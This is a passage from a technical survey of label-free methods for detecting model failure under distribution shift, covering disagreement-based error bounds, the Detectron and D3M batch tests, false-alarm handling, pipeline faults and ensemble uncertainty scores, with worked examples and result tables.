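Suppose a model has an ID error rate of 5%, and a critic disagrees with it on 2% of ID inputs and 30% of new ones. The discrepancy is 28 points, so the bound is 33%. Because these rates come from finite samples, Rosenfeld and Garg add a sampling term:

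**√((n + 4m) · ln(1/δ) / (2nm))**

Here n is the number of labelled ID inputs, m is the number of unlabelled new inputs, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails because of an unlucky sample. With 5,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 1%, the term is 4.8 percentage points, which raises the bound to about 38%. Quadrupling the number of new inputs would lower the term to 4.4 points, while quadrupling the number of ID inputs would lower it to 3.0. With 5,000 ID inputs and 68 new ones, the size of the smallest test sets in the paper's experiments, the term would be 19 points. All these inputs must be separate from those used to train the critic.

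### Is the assumption plausible?

Apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. It is useful because people can judge it more easily than a condition such as calibration on unseen data. It must hold if the correct labelling is among the rules a critic could learn and training finds the critic with the largest discrepancy. But a critic that could learn any rule could also learn to recognise the new data and disagree on all of it, which would make the bound useless.

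Rosenfeld and Garg therefore use only linear critics, which take as input either the features that reach the deployed network's final layer or its logits (the raw scores it gives each class). The correct labelling need not be linear in these inputs, as long as some linear critic has at least as large a discrepancy. Their bound concerns a single trained model, whereas older bounds on error under shift had to cover every pair of classifiers of a given type and were usually too high to be informative.

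Their main argument is that, in natural data, the correct labels are not chosen to make a particular model fail. If every simple rule that fits the ID data implies a low error rate on the new data, they consider a low error rate more likely than a very complicated correct rule. They note that a worst-case labelling would produce an accuracy of exactly 0%, and question whether that ever happens. It happened to 66 of the 270 bracket models, on strings that the researchers had chosen to separate two rules. The argument is weaker for a test set built to expose a shortcut.

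Anyone with labels for the new data can check the assumption afterwards. If the actual error rate is below the bound by more than sampling could explain, the assumption held for that shift. Rosenfeld and Garg applied this test to shifts with at least 500 new images, allowing a one-in-a-million chance of a false result. It confirmed the assumption for 56% of shifts with critics on features and 26% with critics on logits. The test was inconclusive for the other shifts.

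### How the bound performed

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets and compared it with the confidence-based estimators AC, DOC and ATC, and with COT, which compares predicted probabilities on new data with the mix of ID labels. They did not test ALine. In the table, "gap" is the average distance in points between predicted and actual accuracy, and "valid" is the share of cases where actual accuracy was at least as high as predicted. The last two columns cover networks trained with a domain-adversarial method, which penalises features that differ between ID and new data.

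| Method | Gap | Valid | Gap, domain-adversarial | Valid, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 10.6 | 12% | 10.8 | 2% |
| DOC | 10.5 | 17% | 10.9 | 2% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 | 18% |
| COT | 6.9 | 26% | 8.1 | 18% |
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 | 99% | 9.4 | 75% |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 8.3 | 76% | 6.4 | 42% |

Comparing validity is somewhat unfair to the estimators, since even a good estimate will often be slightly too high. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore also tried lowering each estimator's predictions by a fixed amount, chosen on the other datasets to make 95% of them valid. ATC then had the same 15-point gap as the critic on logits and was valid 94% of the time. When they failed, ATC overestimated accuracy by 9 points on average and the critic's bound by 0.1. A lowered ATC estimate is therefore about as good as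 the critic's bound for typical shifts, and the critic is mainly useful for the rare shifts where ATC fails.

### Domain-adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training uses labelled ID data and unlabelled new data to train a classifier. A second network learns to distinguish the two kinds of data using the classifier's features, while the classifier learns features that make this difficult. Ideally, a rule learned on ID data will then also work on the new data.

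Any critic with a large discrepancy can be used to tell the two datasets apart, by guessing "new" when it disagrees with the model and "ID" when it agrees. With equal numbers of both, this guess is right a fraction (1 + Δ)/2 of the time, or 64% in the example above. Training that removes the differences between the datasets therefore keeps every critic's discrepancy small, but it may not make the model's answers correct. For instance, it could give sketches of dogs the same features as photos of cats, and a critic could then not disagree with the model's wrong answers on the sketches without also disagreeing with its answers on the photos.

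This explains why the critic on logits gave a valid bound in only 75% of these cases. When it failed, it overestimated accuracy by about 5 points on average, compared with 10 for ATC. Developers know how they trained a network, so they can anticipate this problem without labels. Judging by the table, they should use features instead of logits for such networks and accept a looser bound.

### Discounting the overlap

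New data often include inputs that are also common in the ID data. If an input is equally common in both, disagreeing on it adds the same amount to both disagreement rates and leaves the discrepancy unchanged. On such inputs, the ID part of the training objective pushes the critic to agree while the OOD part pushes it to disagree. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, argue that this conflict makes training unstable and produces critics that disagree more than necessary.

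They train another classifier to tell new inputs from in-distribution (ID) inputs, and multiply the disagreement loss on each new input by that classifier's estimate of the probability that the input is new. A clearly new input keeps nearly its full weight, and one that could equally well be ID keeps half, while the penalty for disagreeing on similar ID inputs stays the same. In 4,000 small artificial datasets, the resulting bound was tighter than the original, especially when the new and ID inputs overlapped heavily.

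The method also assumes that the model's errors within the overlap make up no larger a share of the new data than of the ID data. This can fail even if the model is just as reliable on each input as before. For example, if the model errs on 10% of the inputs in the overlap, and the overlap grows from 20% of the ID data to 40% of the new data, these errors grow from 2% of the data to 4%.

On real shifts without domain-adversarial training, Mishra and Liu reduced the average gap for critics on logits from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the share of valid bounds fell from 98.9% to 93.4%. They had set δ to 1%, so the bound failed several times as often as it should have. They suspect their method sometimes overestimates the overlap. Domain-adversarial training creates overlap artificially, and only 73% of the bounds were valid when it was used. The tighter bound is better treated as a cautious estimate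 than a guarantee.

### The choice of training loss

A critic can't be trained by directly maximising the number of disagreements, because small changes in its weights usually leave that number unchanged, so training minimises a smooth loss. On ID data this is the usual cross-entropy loss, with the deployed model's answers as the labels. Reversing the sign of that loss on the new data works badly, because a critic can make the total loss arbitrarily low by disagreeing with extreme confidence on a few inputs while agreeing on the rest.

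Rosenfeld and Garg use a loss that avoids this. If s is the critic's score for the class the model chose, and s̄ is its average score for the other classes, the loss is proportional to

**log(1 + exp(s − s̄))**

The loss approaches zero as s falls further below s̄, so extreme disagreement on one input cannot make up for agreement on others. In the paper's experiments, this loss produced larger discrepancies on average than two earlier losses, one of which was designed for training varied ensembles.

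Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that this loss can miss the largest discrepancy when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic. The same is true of the loss in the Detectron test for harmful shifts. The best critic disagrees wherever an input is more common in the new data than in the ID data. With ten classes, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss makes the critic disagree only if the input is more than 1.8 times as common, and Detectron's only if more than nine times as common.

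Suppose a group of similar inputs makes up 3% of the ID data and 4% of the new data. If the critic disagreed with the model on all of them, the discrepancy would rise by one percentage point. But Rosenfeld and Garg's loss is lowest when the critic gives the class the model predicts a probability of about 16% and each of the other nine classes about 9%. The model's class is still the most probable, so the critic agrees with the model and the discrepancy doesn't rise.

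Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the critic gives the model's class. For the same group, this loss is lowest at p = 43%, however the critic divides the other 57%. The critic disagrees with the model if it puts most of that 57% on one class, but still agrees if it spreads it evenly, giving each of the other classes about 6%. Marchant and colleagues say the new loss is consistent (minimising it maximises the discrepancy) for any number of classes. But their proof assumes the most probable class has a probability above one half, which is guaranteed only with two classes. With more classes, the new loss allows the best critic in cases where the older ones exclude it, but does not ensure that training finds it.

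The new loss found a larger discrepancy than Rosenfeld and Garg's in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. A larger discrepancy makes the bound looser, but the bound is only justified if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the correct labelling. In the earlier example, suppose the actual OOD error is 45% and a better critic would have disagreed on 50% of the new inputs instead of 30%. The better critic would give a valid bound of 53% before the sampling term. The weaker critic's bound of about 38% is tighter but falls below the actual error.

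The table shows some of Marchant and colleagues' results for critics on logits. Each row comes from a single run, so the totals over many shifts are better evidence for comparing the losses. Entity-13 tests a network on unfamiliar subtypes of 13 broad categories.

| Shift | Actual error | Bound, Detectron's loss | Bound, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss | Bound, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 9.3% | 14.9% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
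| CIFAR-10 to pixelated photos | 32.0% | 28.1% | 47.9% | 76.9% |
| Entity-13 | 46.5% | 34.7% | 48.4% | 44.2% |
| OfficeHome, product to everyday photos | 24.6% | 47.4% | 97.4% | 100% |

Detectron's loss gave invalid bounds for the pixelated photos and Entity-13, and the new loss also gave an invalid bound for Entity-13. On OfficeHome, the new loss gave a valid but uninformative bound. Across all the models with domain-adversarial training, the new loss reduced the number of invalid bounds from 13 to 6.

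Marchant and colleagues also attacked the bound by making small changes to the new images that raised the model's error while keeping the critic in agreement with it. When they altered half of the pixelated photos, the actual error was 48.9%. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss gave a bound of 43.9%, which is invalid because it is below the actual error, while the new loss gave 65.3%. A better loss helps, but the argument for trusting the bound assumes that nobody has chosen the data to make the model fail, which is not true under attack.

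### What a critic can and cannot find

A critic can reveal a rule that every ordinary model missed if the network's features contain the necessary information but its final layer makes little use of it. Rosenfeld and Garg cite evidence that this is common, since linear classifiers on the features of ordinary networks can be accurate even after large shifts. The passive sentences in HANS, which all 100 BERT runs failed on, may be an example. If BERT's features distinguish who helped whom in a passive sentence, a critic could agree with a run on MNLI and disagree with it on the passives, which would make the bound high.

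The disagreement would not show that the critic was right, since the critic might only have learned to recognise passives and reverse the model's answer. A high bound means the ID data do not rule out a high error rate. The next step is to label some of the inputs on which the critic and the model disagree.

A critic trained on a network's features cannot recover information the network has discarded. Suppose a bracket model's features record only the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The critic then cannot distinguish ))(( from (()). It can do no better than reject every string with equal counts, so it disagrees with the model on all the new strings and on the properly nested half of the ID strings. The discrepancy is 50 points and the bound is about 50%, but the actual error is 100%. If half of the new strings had unequal counts, as in the ID data, and the lengths also matched, the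 features would not distinguish the new data from the ID data. Every critic's discrepancy would be zero, although the model would be wrong on half of the new strings.

Logits discard more information than features do. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried keeping only the directions in which the features vary most, and found that the bound became invalid for many shifts when they kept too few. They noticed a warning sign that can be seen without labels. A critic quickly learns to agree with the model on ID data when enough directions are kept, but its agreement rises slowly and unevenly when too few are. They score this by dividing the highest agreement rate by the starting rate plus the sizes of all the rises and drops up to that peak. A rise with no drops scores 1. A path from 60% to 80%, down to 65% and up to 90% scores 90/120, or 0.75. The score was roughly linearly related to how tight the bound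 was.

This score would not expose the bracket model, because a critic that sees all the features can match the model on ID data by copying its final layer. A developer who suspects that a network has discarded important information can train the critic on features from a differently pretrained network, or let the critic learn its own. The critic could then use that information, but it would also have more ways to recognise the new data and disagree with the model on all of it.

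## Raising an alarm from a small batch of unlabelled inputs

The critic's bound is too loose to be useful when there are only a few dozen new inputs. A monitoring team can still check whether critics disagree with the deployed model more on the new batch than on in-distribution batches of the same size.

### How Detectron works

The Detectron test, from *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, copies the deployed model and trains the copy further to make a critic. The critic learns to predict the correct labels on the original training data and to disagree with the deployed model's predictions on the new batch.

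A batch of 50 inputs is too small to split between training the critic and measuring disagreement, so Detectron uses the whole batch for both. The disagreement rate alone is then weak evidence of shift, because a flexible model can memorise 50 exceptions whether or not the data have shifted.

To limit this, each new input gets a weight of 1/(batch size + 1), compared with 1 for a training example. For a batch of 50, disagreeing on every new input counts for only 50/51 as much as one correct answer on the training data, so giving up a correct answer cannot improve the critic's objective. This argument applies to counts of right and wrong answers, but training minimises a smooth loss, so training also stops if the critic's accuracy on held-out ID data falls more than five points below the deployed model's.

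Detectron trains up to five critics in sequence, each on the inputs where all earlier critics agree with the deployed model. The disagreement rate is the share of the batch on which at least one critic disagrees with that model.

Before deployment, the team can set the alarm threshold by repeating the whole procedure on 100 random batches of unseen ID data, with the same batch size and training settings. If the 95th percentile of disagreement is 12 of 50 inputs, the test raises an alarm at 13 or more.

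Training the critics for longer doesn't always help. With batches of 100 CIFAR images, the gap in disagreement between shifted and unshifted batches peaked after about 50 training steps, then shrank as the critics learned to disagree on everything. Ten steps were enough to separate the two kinds of batch almost perfectly.

A second version of the test averages the class probabilities of the deployed model and the critics for each input. It then computes the entropy of the average, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over the classes. The test raises an alarm if the entropies in the new batch differ too much from those in ID data.

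### Detection rates

The tests of Detectron used three shifts that reduce a model's performance. Accuracy fell from 87% to 77% on CIFAR-10.1 and from 93% to 81% on images from a new hospital in Camelyon17. The third model, which diagnoses heart disease, was trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, fell from 0.88 to 0.70.

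The table gives the percentage of shifted batches that each method detected with 10, 20 and 50 inputs, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, disagreement | 23 / 40 / 74 | 10 / 11 / 13 | 2 / 0 / 32 |
| Ensemble, entropy | 33 / 52 / 68 | 14 / 26 / 82 | 13 / 32 / 64 |
| Classifier trained to tell new from ID data | 3 / 4 / 4 | 11 / 59 / 59 | 15 / 51 / 98 |
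| Detectron, disagreement | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 | 24 / 57 / 82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 35 / 56 / 92 | 97 / 100 / 100 | 45 / 88 / 100 |

With 50 images from Camelyon17, ordinary ensemble disagreement detected the shift 13% of the time and Detectron 96%. The ensemble had five networks trained from different seeds, and its test counted the images on which they did not all agree. The low detection rate suggests that this count hardly rose at the new hospital, even though the deployed network lost 12 points of accuracy there. Detectron trains its critics to find a different rule, which ordinary training does not reward.

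Part of the difference comes from counting answers instead of using probabilities. The same ensemble detected the shift 82% of the time when tested on entropy, so the networks had become less certain without often changing their answers. With only ten images, though, ensemble entropy detected 14% of shifted batches and Detectron detected 97%. The heart-disease column is a less direct comparison, because Detectron used boosted decision trees there and the ensembles used small neural networks.

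Changing the loss can improve the test when there are more than two classes. Marchant and colleagues ran Detectron on the heart data with five grades of disease, comparing the original loss with their own. They measured the chance that a shifted batch scores higher than an unshifted one. Their loss raised this chance from 0.82 to 0.91 with batches of 10 patients, and from 0.91 to 0.98 with batches of 20.

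### Harmful and harmless shifts

Under Detectron's definition, a shift is harmful if some models that do well on in-distribution data disagree with one another more often on the new data than on in-distribution data. Such a shift doesn't necessarily make the deployed model less accurate, since it may be the one that is right when the models disagree.

Detectron detected the Camelyon17 shift from ten unlabelled images 97% of the time. A team that labelled ten images and raised an alarm if the model got three or more wrong would detect a fall in accuracy from 93% to 81% only 29% of the time, and would get a false alarm about 3% of the time if accuracy stayed at 93%. Detectron must therefore be responding to the unfamiliar appearance of the images as well as to errors. All three test shifts lowered performance, so the results don't show how often a harmless shift would raise an alarm.

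Whether a batch raises an alarm depends partly on how flexible the critics are. In an example with a curved boundary between two classes, critics limited to straight-line boundaries could not disagree even on a distant group of new inputs. Critics with the right kind of curve disagreed on the distant group but not on a nearby one, and more flexible critics disagreed on both. Critics that are too simple can therefore miss a harmful shift, while very flexible ones may raise alarms about small changes.

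False alarms can also harm people. Detectron quickly raised an alarm when a model trained on pictures of light-skinned celebrities received pictures of celebrities who were not light-skinned. Its developers warn that some groups of patients may receive worse care if a hospital relies on such alarms to decide where to use a model, and that an alarm is no substitute for collecting more diverse data.

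### D3M

Detectron needs the training data and has to train new critics for every batch. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid both with a method called D3M, which has three stages:

1. **Train.** The network's last layer gives a bell curve of possible scores for each class instead of a single score. Averaging over these curves gives the deployed model's prediction.
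2. **Calibrate.** For each input in a held-out ID batch, D3M samples scores from the curves, converts them to probabilities and draws a class at random. It does this 5,000 times and records the highest rate at which any set of draws disagrees with the model's predictions. It repeats this for 1,000 ID batches.
3. **Deploy.** D3M computes the same maximum for each new batch and raises an alarm if it reaches the chosen percentile of the ID values.

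Monitoring then requires only running the network and drawing samples, so a hospital doesn't have to keep the patient records used for training on the device or retrain a model while it is in use.

Sampling only the last layer produces models that mostly agree, so D3M also draws the classes at random. It makes these draws separately for each input, so a set of draws does not represent one consistent alternative rule. The disagreement rate mainly reflects how unsure the model is. If each of 50 inputs has a 10% chance of getting a different class, the highest number of disagreements in 5,000 sets of draws is typically about 14. If the chance is 20%, it is about 21. A model that is confidently wrong would therefore not set off an alarm.

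The table gives D3M's average detection rate for each batch size, with the standard deviation between ten training runs in brackets.

| Shift | 10 inputs | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 40% (10) | 45% (10) | 74% (12) | 91% (11) | 99% (1) |
| Camelyon17 | 89% (20) | 93% (5) | 99% (2) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |
| Heart disease | 38% (19) | 25% (28) | 69% (33) | 93% (10) | 99% (1) |

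With 50 heart patients, one training run might detect nearly every shifted batch and another only a third of them. Even these figures are favourable to D3M, because Nguyen and colleagues left out runs whose false-alarm rate on held-out ID data was too high. They also chose settings partly by how well they detected the test shifts, which a team that has never seen the shift cannot do. Finally, they allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%, while the Detectron figures they compare with D3M match those measured at 5%. D3M is not clearly better at detecting shifts, so its main advantage is convenience.

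The hospital data cover more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, and the models predict whether a patient will die within 14 days. The performance of a model trained on patients from before 2018 hardly changed over later half-year periods. When these periods were monitored in batches of 200 patients, D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. A second model, trained on patients aged 18 to 52, was tested on batches that included patients over 85, whose death rate was almost ten times as high. Its performance fell clearly when the share of older patients was large, and every method detected the shift.

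This is better evidence than detection rates on harmful shifts alone. But the harmful shift was much more extreme than the harmless one, so a monitor that responded only to the size of a shift could have passed both tests. A harder test would use a large change in the patient population that did not reduce accuracy.

### What D3M's guarantees require

Nguyen and colleagues prove that an idealised D3M has few false alarms and detects harmful shifts if it has enough data. This version searches all models with a low enough ID error for the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. The real D3M only samples predictions, and may draw some that no model with such a low error would make. The proofs also assume two classes, independent inputs, covariate shift, and a correct rule among the models searched.

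As with Detectron, a shift is harmful here if some model with low ID error disagrees with the deployed model more on the shifted data than on ID data. If the assumptions hold, any shift that lowers the deployed model's accuracy is harmful in this sense, because the correct rule is itself such a model. A shift can also meet this definition without lowering accuracy.

The guarantee against false alarms doesn't cover every shift that leaves accuracy unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which it would, but the condition cannot be met. Suppose no set of inputs is more than 10 percentage points more common in one dataset than in the other. Disagreement can then rise by at most 10 points, but the condition requires a rise of at least 20.

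The proofs also show that more data do not always help. If the search allows models with up to 10% error, one of them may disagree with the deployed model on as many as 20% of ID inputs. If the highest disagreement on the new data is only 15%, disagreement will not reveal the shift, however large the batch. A more accurate deployed model helps, because the search can then use a stricter error limit.

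### Batch size, false alarms and repeated tests

A larger batch makes detection more likely but takes longer to collect. If a very small batch raises no alarm, that is only weak evidence that the distribution has not shifted. With ten CIFAR-10.1 images, the disagreement version of Detectron missed the shift 63% of the time.

Even a good test can raise mostly false alarms when harmful shifts are rare. Suppose one batch in 100 comes from a harmful shift, and the test detects 83% of these, with a false-alarm rate of 5% on the rest. Among 10,000 batches, it raises 83 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 14% of its alarms are correct. A team should choose the false-alarm rate based on how many alarms it has time to investigate.

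The actual false alarm rate may also differ from the chosen one. With 100 calibration batches, a threshold set for 5% could easily give 2% to 10%. With 1,000 batches, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%. Ties are another problem in small batches, because the disagreement rate among ten inputs can take only 11 values. Detectron raises an alarm only when the disagreement rate exceeds the threshold, but D3M also raises one when the two are equal, which can push false alarms above the chosen rate. A team can check the actual false alarm rate on ID batches that it did not use for calibration.

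Detectron and D3M control false alarms for each batch separately. A team that tests one batch a day at a 5% false alarm rate should expect about 18 false alarms a year. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. To keep that chance at 5%, the team could divide the rate by 30, but it would then need at least 600 calibration batches to set the threshold. With Detectron, that could mean training 3,000 critics.

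Waiting for two alarms in a row is simpler. If the batches are independent, this cuts the false-alarm rate from one in 20 for a single batch to one in 400 for any given pair. A test that detects 83% of shifted batches will then detect 69% of shifts from the first two batches.

Sequential tests are designed for continuous monitoring. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes methods based on a running score that starts at one and never falls below zero. Without a shift, the score's expected value does not rise, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the team checks it. Solozobov recommends these methods for future work but uses fixed thresholds in his experiment.

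### After an alarm

An alarm doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen, or by how much. To find the cause, the team can start with the inputs on which the critics disagreed. In Detectron's CIFAR experiments, the deployed model was more accurate on the images that remained after these were removed, so the disputed images included a disproportionate share of its errors. Estimating the overall error rate, however, requires labels for a random sample.

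The cause of an alarm may be a fault in the data pipeline. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity may fall because people are listening less, or because the system has failed to match some users with their listening records and entered zeros. The service may need to retrain the model in the first case and repair the pipeline in the second.

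The fault can also look like a change in the correct answers. Many users with zero recorded activity are still listening, so this group is less likely to leave than it used to be. Leest and colleagues simulated a change in behaviour and a failure of the matching, and estimated the model's F1 score in each case by reweighting old labelled examples to resemble the new data. The average error was 0.01 when behaviour had changed. It was 0.16 when the matching had failed, which was worse than the error of 0.09 from assuming that the score had not changed.

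They propose recording whether each step in the pipeline worked, and then reproducing any fault on old labelled data. For example, if matching failed for half the users, the team sets the activity of a random half of the old users to zero and measures how much worse the model does. It also reweights the old users to match changes in the population, using only features that the fault did not affect. This estimates the model's current performance and how much a repair would improve it. In their experiments, separating the effect of the fault from that of the population change generally made both estimates more accurate.

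The team can switch to a fallback or have people review more of the model's decisions while it investigates the alarm. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that hospitals log alarms for regular review by the staff responsible for their models. Retraining immediately would be a mistake if a broken data pipeline caused the alarm, because the new model would learn from the faulty data.

### Changes that leave no trace in the inputs

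Fraud labels can take months to arrive, and in that time the correct answers may change even if the inputs don't. Solozobov used about 590,000 online transactions to train a simple fraud model on the first 30 days and test three kinds of monitor on the next five 30-day periods. The monitors tracked the inputs, the model's scores and its uncertainty.

The monitors' combined reading changed in all five periods when he added noise to three of the features, and also when he altered both features and labels. When he relabelled a growing share of fraudulent transactions as legitimate and left the features alone, the reading did not change in any period. By the last period, the model's F1 score was 0.008, compared with 0.142 without the relabelling.

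Detecting five out of five is less impressive than it seems, because Solozobov compared each altered period with an unaltered copy of the same period, which a real monitoring team would not have.

Solozobov did not test disagreement between models, but rates it as moderately able to detect changes in the correct answers. Fixed models cannot detect such changes if the inputs stay the same, because their predictions stay the same too. A newer model could reveal the change by disagreeing with the old one, but only if it had learned from recent labels. He also notes that disagreement misses changes that affect all the models alike, and that fraudsters can deliberately imitate legitimate transactions.

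He recommends checking predictions against true labels at intervals shorter than the longest time an organisation can accept a failure going undetected. Few labels can be enough. Suppose a team labels 100 random inputs a month for a model that is normally 90% accurate, and investigates if 16 or more predictions are wrong. It will have a false alarm in about 4% of months, and will detect a fall to 80% accuracy about 87% of the time, even if the inputs look the same as before.

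## Flagging individual unfamiliar inputs

To choose which scans a radiologist should read, a hospital needs a score for each scan rather than an alarm about a batch. An ensemble can provide this score by measuring how much its members' class probabilities differ.

### From predictions to a score

Uncertainty about a single input has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself. D'Angelo and Henning give the example of a blurry image that doesn't contain enough information to identify the object (*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, 2021). Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which rule is correct, and more training data could reduce it. If the members of an ensemble have learned different rules that all fit the training data, their disagreement is a natural measure of epistemic uncertainty.

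The usual way to separate the two starts from entropy. If p(k) is the probability of class k, the entropy in bits is

**H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) log₂ p(k)**

Let pₘ be the prediction of member m, M the number of members, and p̄ their average prediction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a member is from the average:

**KL(pₘ‖p̄) = Σₖ pₘ(k) log₂ pₘ(k) − Σₖ pₘ(k) log₂ p̄(k)**

The first sum is −H(pₘ). Averaging the second sum over all members replaces pₘ(k) with p̄(k), which makes that term H(p̄). The average divergence is therefore H(p̄) minus the average entropy of the members, and rearranging gives

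**H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ‖p̄)**

The left side is the predictive entropy, or total uncertainty. The first term on the right is how unsure the members are individually, and the second is how much they differ. The second term is also called the mutual information, because it equals the information we would gain about the predicted class by learning which member made the prediction.

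*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar split using variance. It measures a prediction's uncertainty as 1 − Σₖ p(k)², so the uncertainty of the average prediction equals the members' average uncertainty plus the variance of their probabilities, summed over the classes.

The table applies these measures to three invented chest scans. Five networks estimate the probability of pneumonia, and the average is 60% each time.

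| Members' probabilities | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information | Variance | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% from all five | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 5–0 |
| 70% from three, 45% from two | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 3–2 |
| 98% from three, 3% from two | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 3–2 |

Predictive entropy is the same for all three scans, so it cannot distinguish members that are all unsure from members that are confident but disagree. Counting votes separates the first scan from the others but treats a mild split like a severe one. Mutual information and variance separate all three. If the members are right about the first scan, it is ambiguous and a sharper image might help. The third scan probably belongs to a kind that the training data did not show how to label, so a specialist's label would be more useful than a sharper image.

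As with batch alarms, a team can use held-out ID data to set the threshold for flagging an input. If radiologists can recheck 5% of ordinary scans and the team has 2,000 held-out scans, the threshold is about the hundredth-highest score. This sets the rate of false flags but doesn't show how many unfamiliar scans will exceed the threshold.

### Deep ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) popularised this use of ensembles. The method is to train about five networks that differ only in their random seed and average their predicted probabilities.

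"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles" describes networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on images of letters. The predictive entropy on letters rose with the number of networks, much faster than it did with dropout, which takes several predictions from one network. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Results were similar for networks trained on house numbers and tested on photos of objects, and for networks trained on dogs and tested on other ImageNet classes.

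In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared ensembles with several other methods on images, text and 37 million records of online adverts. They distorted the images in 16 ways, each at five strengths. Ensembles did best on most measures. Five networks gave most of the benefit, though using up to 50 still helped. In the text experiment, only ensembles had consistently higher entropy on newsgroups missing from the training data.

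Every method got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's confidence to match its accuracy on in-distribution data, worked well on ordinary test data but poorly after a strong shift. Ensembles were not always best. A method that learns a distribution over the network's weights did better on shifted handwritten digits, and dropout gave better probabilities on the most heavily altered adverts.

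The main scores in both papers were confidence and predictive entropy, which also reflect each member's own uncertainty. The results therefore show that ensembles give useful warnings, but not that disagreement among the members is the reason.

### Recent benchmarks

Ensembles still do well against other methods that measure uncertainty from a model's predictions. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compares four methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. An ensemble of independent networks distinguished house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUC above 0.92. It did better than a single network, dropout or BatchEnsemble, a less compute-intensive method whose members share most of their weights.

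Adding networks soon brings little improvement. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) tests methods that output a set of possible probabilities instead of a single estimate. The best ensemble method averaged 0.914 across five unfamiliar datasets with five networks and 0.922 with ten, where 1 is perfect. A method that needs only one network averaged 0.867. Another five-member method, CreBNN, averaged 0.833, so having several members doesn't guarantee better detection.

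Detecting unfamiliar inputs well doesn't always require an ensemble. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines several scoring methods on a single trained network. Compared with using the network's confidence alone, this raised AUROC, averaged over six unfamiliar datasets, from 0.92 to 0.97 for a CIFAR-10 network and from 0.76 to 0.92 for a CIFAR-100 network. These figures can't be ranked against those for ensembles, because the networks and datasets differ. Still, for a developer with one trained network, combining scores is worth trying before training four more.

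### Local ensembles

In *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) test whether the training data determine a network's prediction for a given input. The data do not determine it if small changes to the weights can alter the prediction without changing the training loss. Their method measures how much the prediction varies under such changes, and it needs only one trained network.

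A network's training loss rises steeply when its weights move in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, shows which are which. The method has four steps:

1. Find the m directions in which the loss curves most steeply. All directions at right angles to these count as flat.
2. For a new input, calculate the gradient of the prediction, which shows how it responds to a small change in each weight.
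3. Remove the part of the gradient that lies along the steep directions.
4. Use the length of what remains as the score.

For example, suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the features x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example. The data then determine only the sum of the weights, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount is a flat direction. The gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights is (x₁, x₂), and an input's score is the length of that gradient along the flat direction, |x₁ − x₂|/√2. The input (3, 3) scores 0 because every model that fits the data gives the same prediction for it. The input (3, 1) scores 1.41, even though both values may be common in the training data.

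The score approximates the disagreement within an ensemble of networks very close to the trained one. If the weights move by a random step Δ in the flat directions, with variance ε in each, the prediction changes by approximately g·Δ, where g is the gradient. The variance of this change is ε times the squared length of g's projection onto the flat directions, so its standard deviation, which measures the ensemble's disagreement, is proportional to the score.

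On four tabular datasets, Madras and colleagues compared the score with the spread of predictions among 20 separately trained networks. The correlation ranged from 0.50 for diabetes patients to 0.87 for wines. If m, the number of directions treated as steep, is too low, some directions that the data do constrain count as flat, and if it is too high, the score misses some flat directions. Storing the steep directions also takes a lot of memory for large networks.

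A harder test used photos of celebrities. The researchers trained a network to recognise men from photos in which all the men wore glasses and none of the women did. It was wrong on 3% of new photos that followed this pattern and 98% of those that broke it. One version of the score separated the two kinds of photo with an AUROC of 0.77, slightly better than the network's confidence at 0.74. Another version had an AUROC of 0.36, worse than chance. When the network was trained to predict whether annotators had called the person attractive, neither version exceeded 0.58, although the network was wrong on at least 90% of the photos that broke the pattern.

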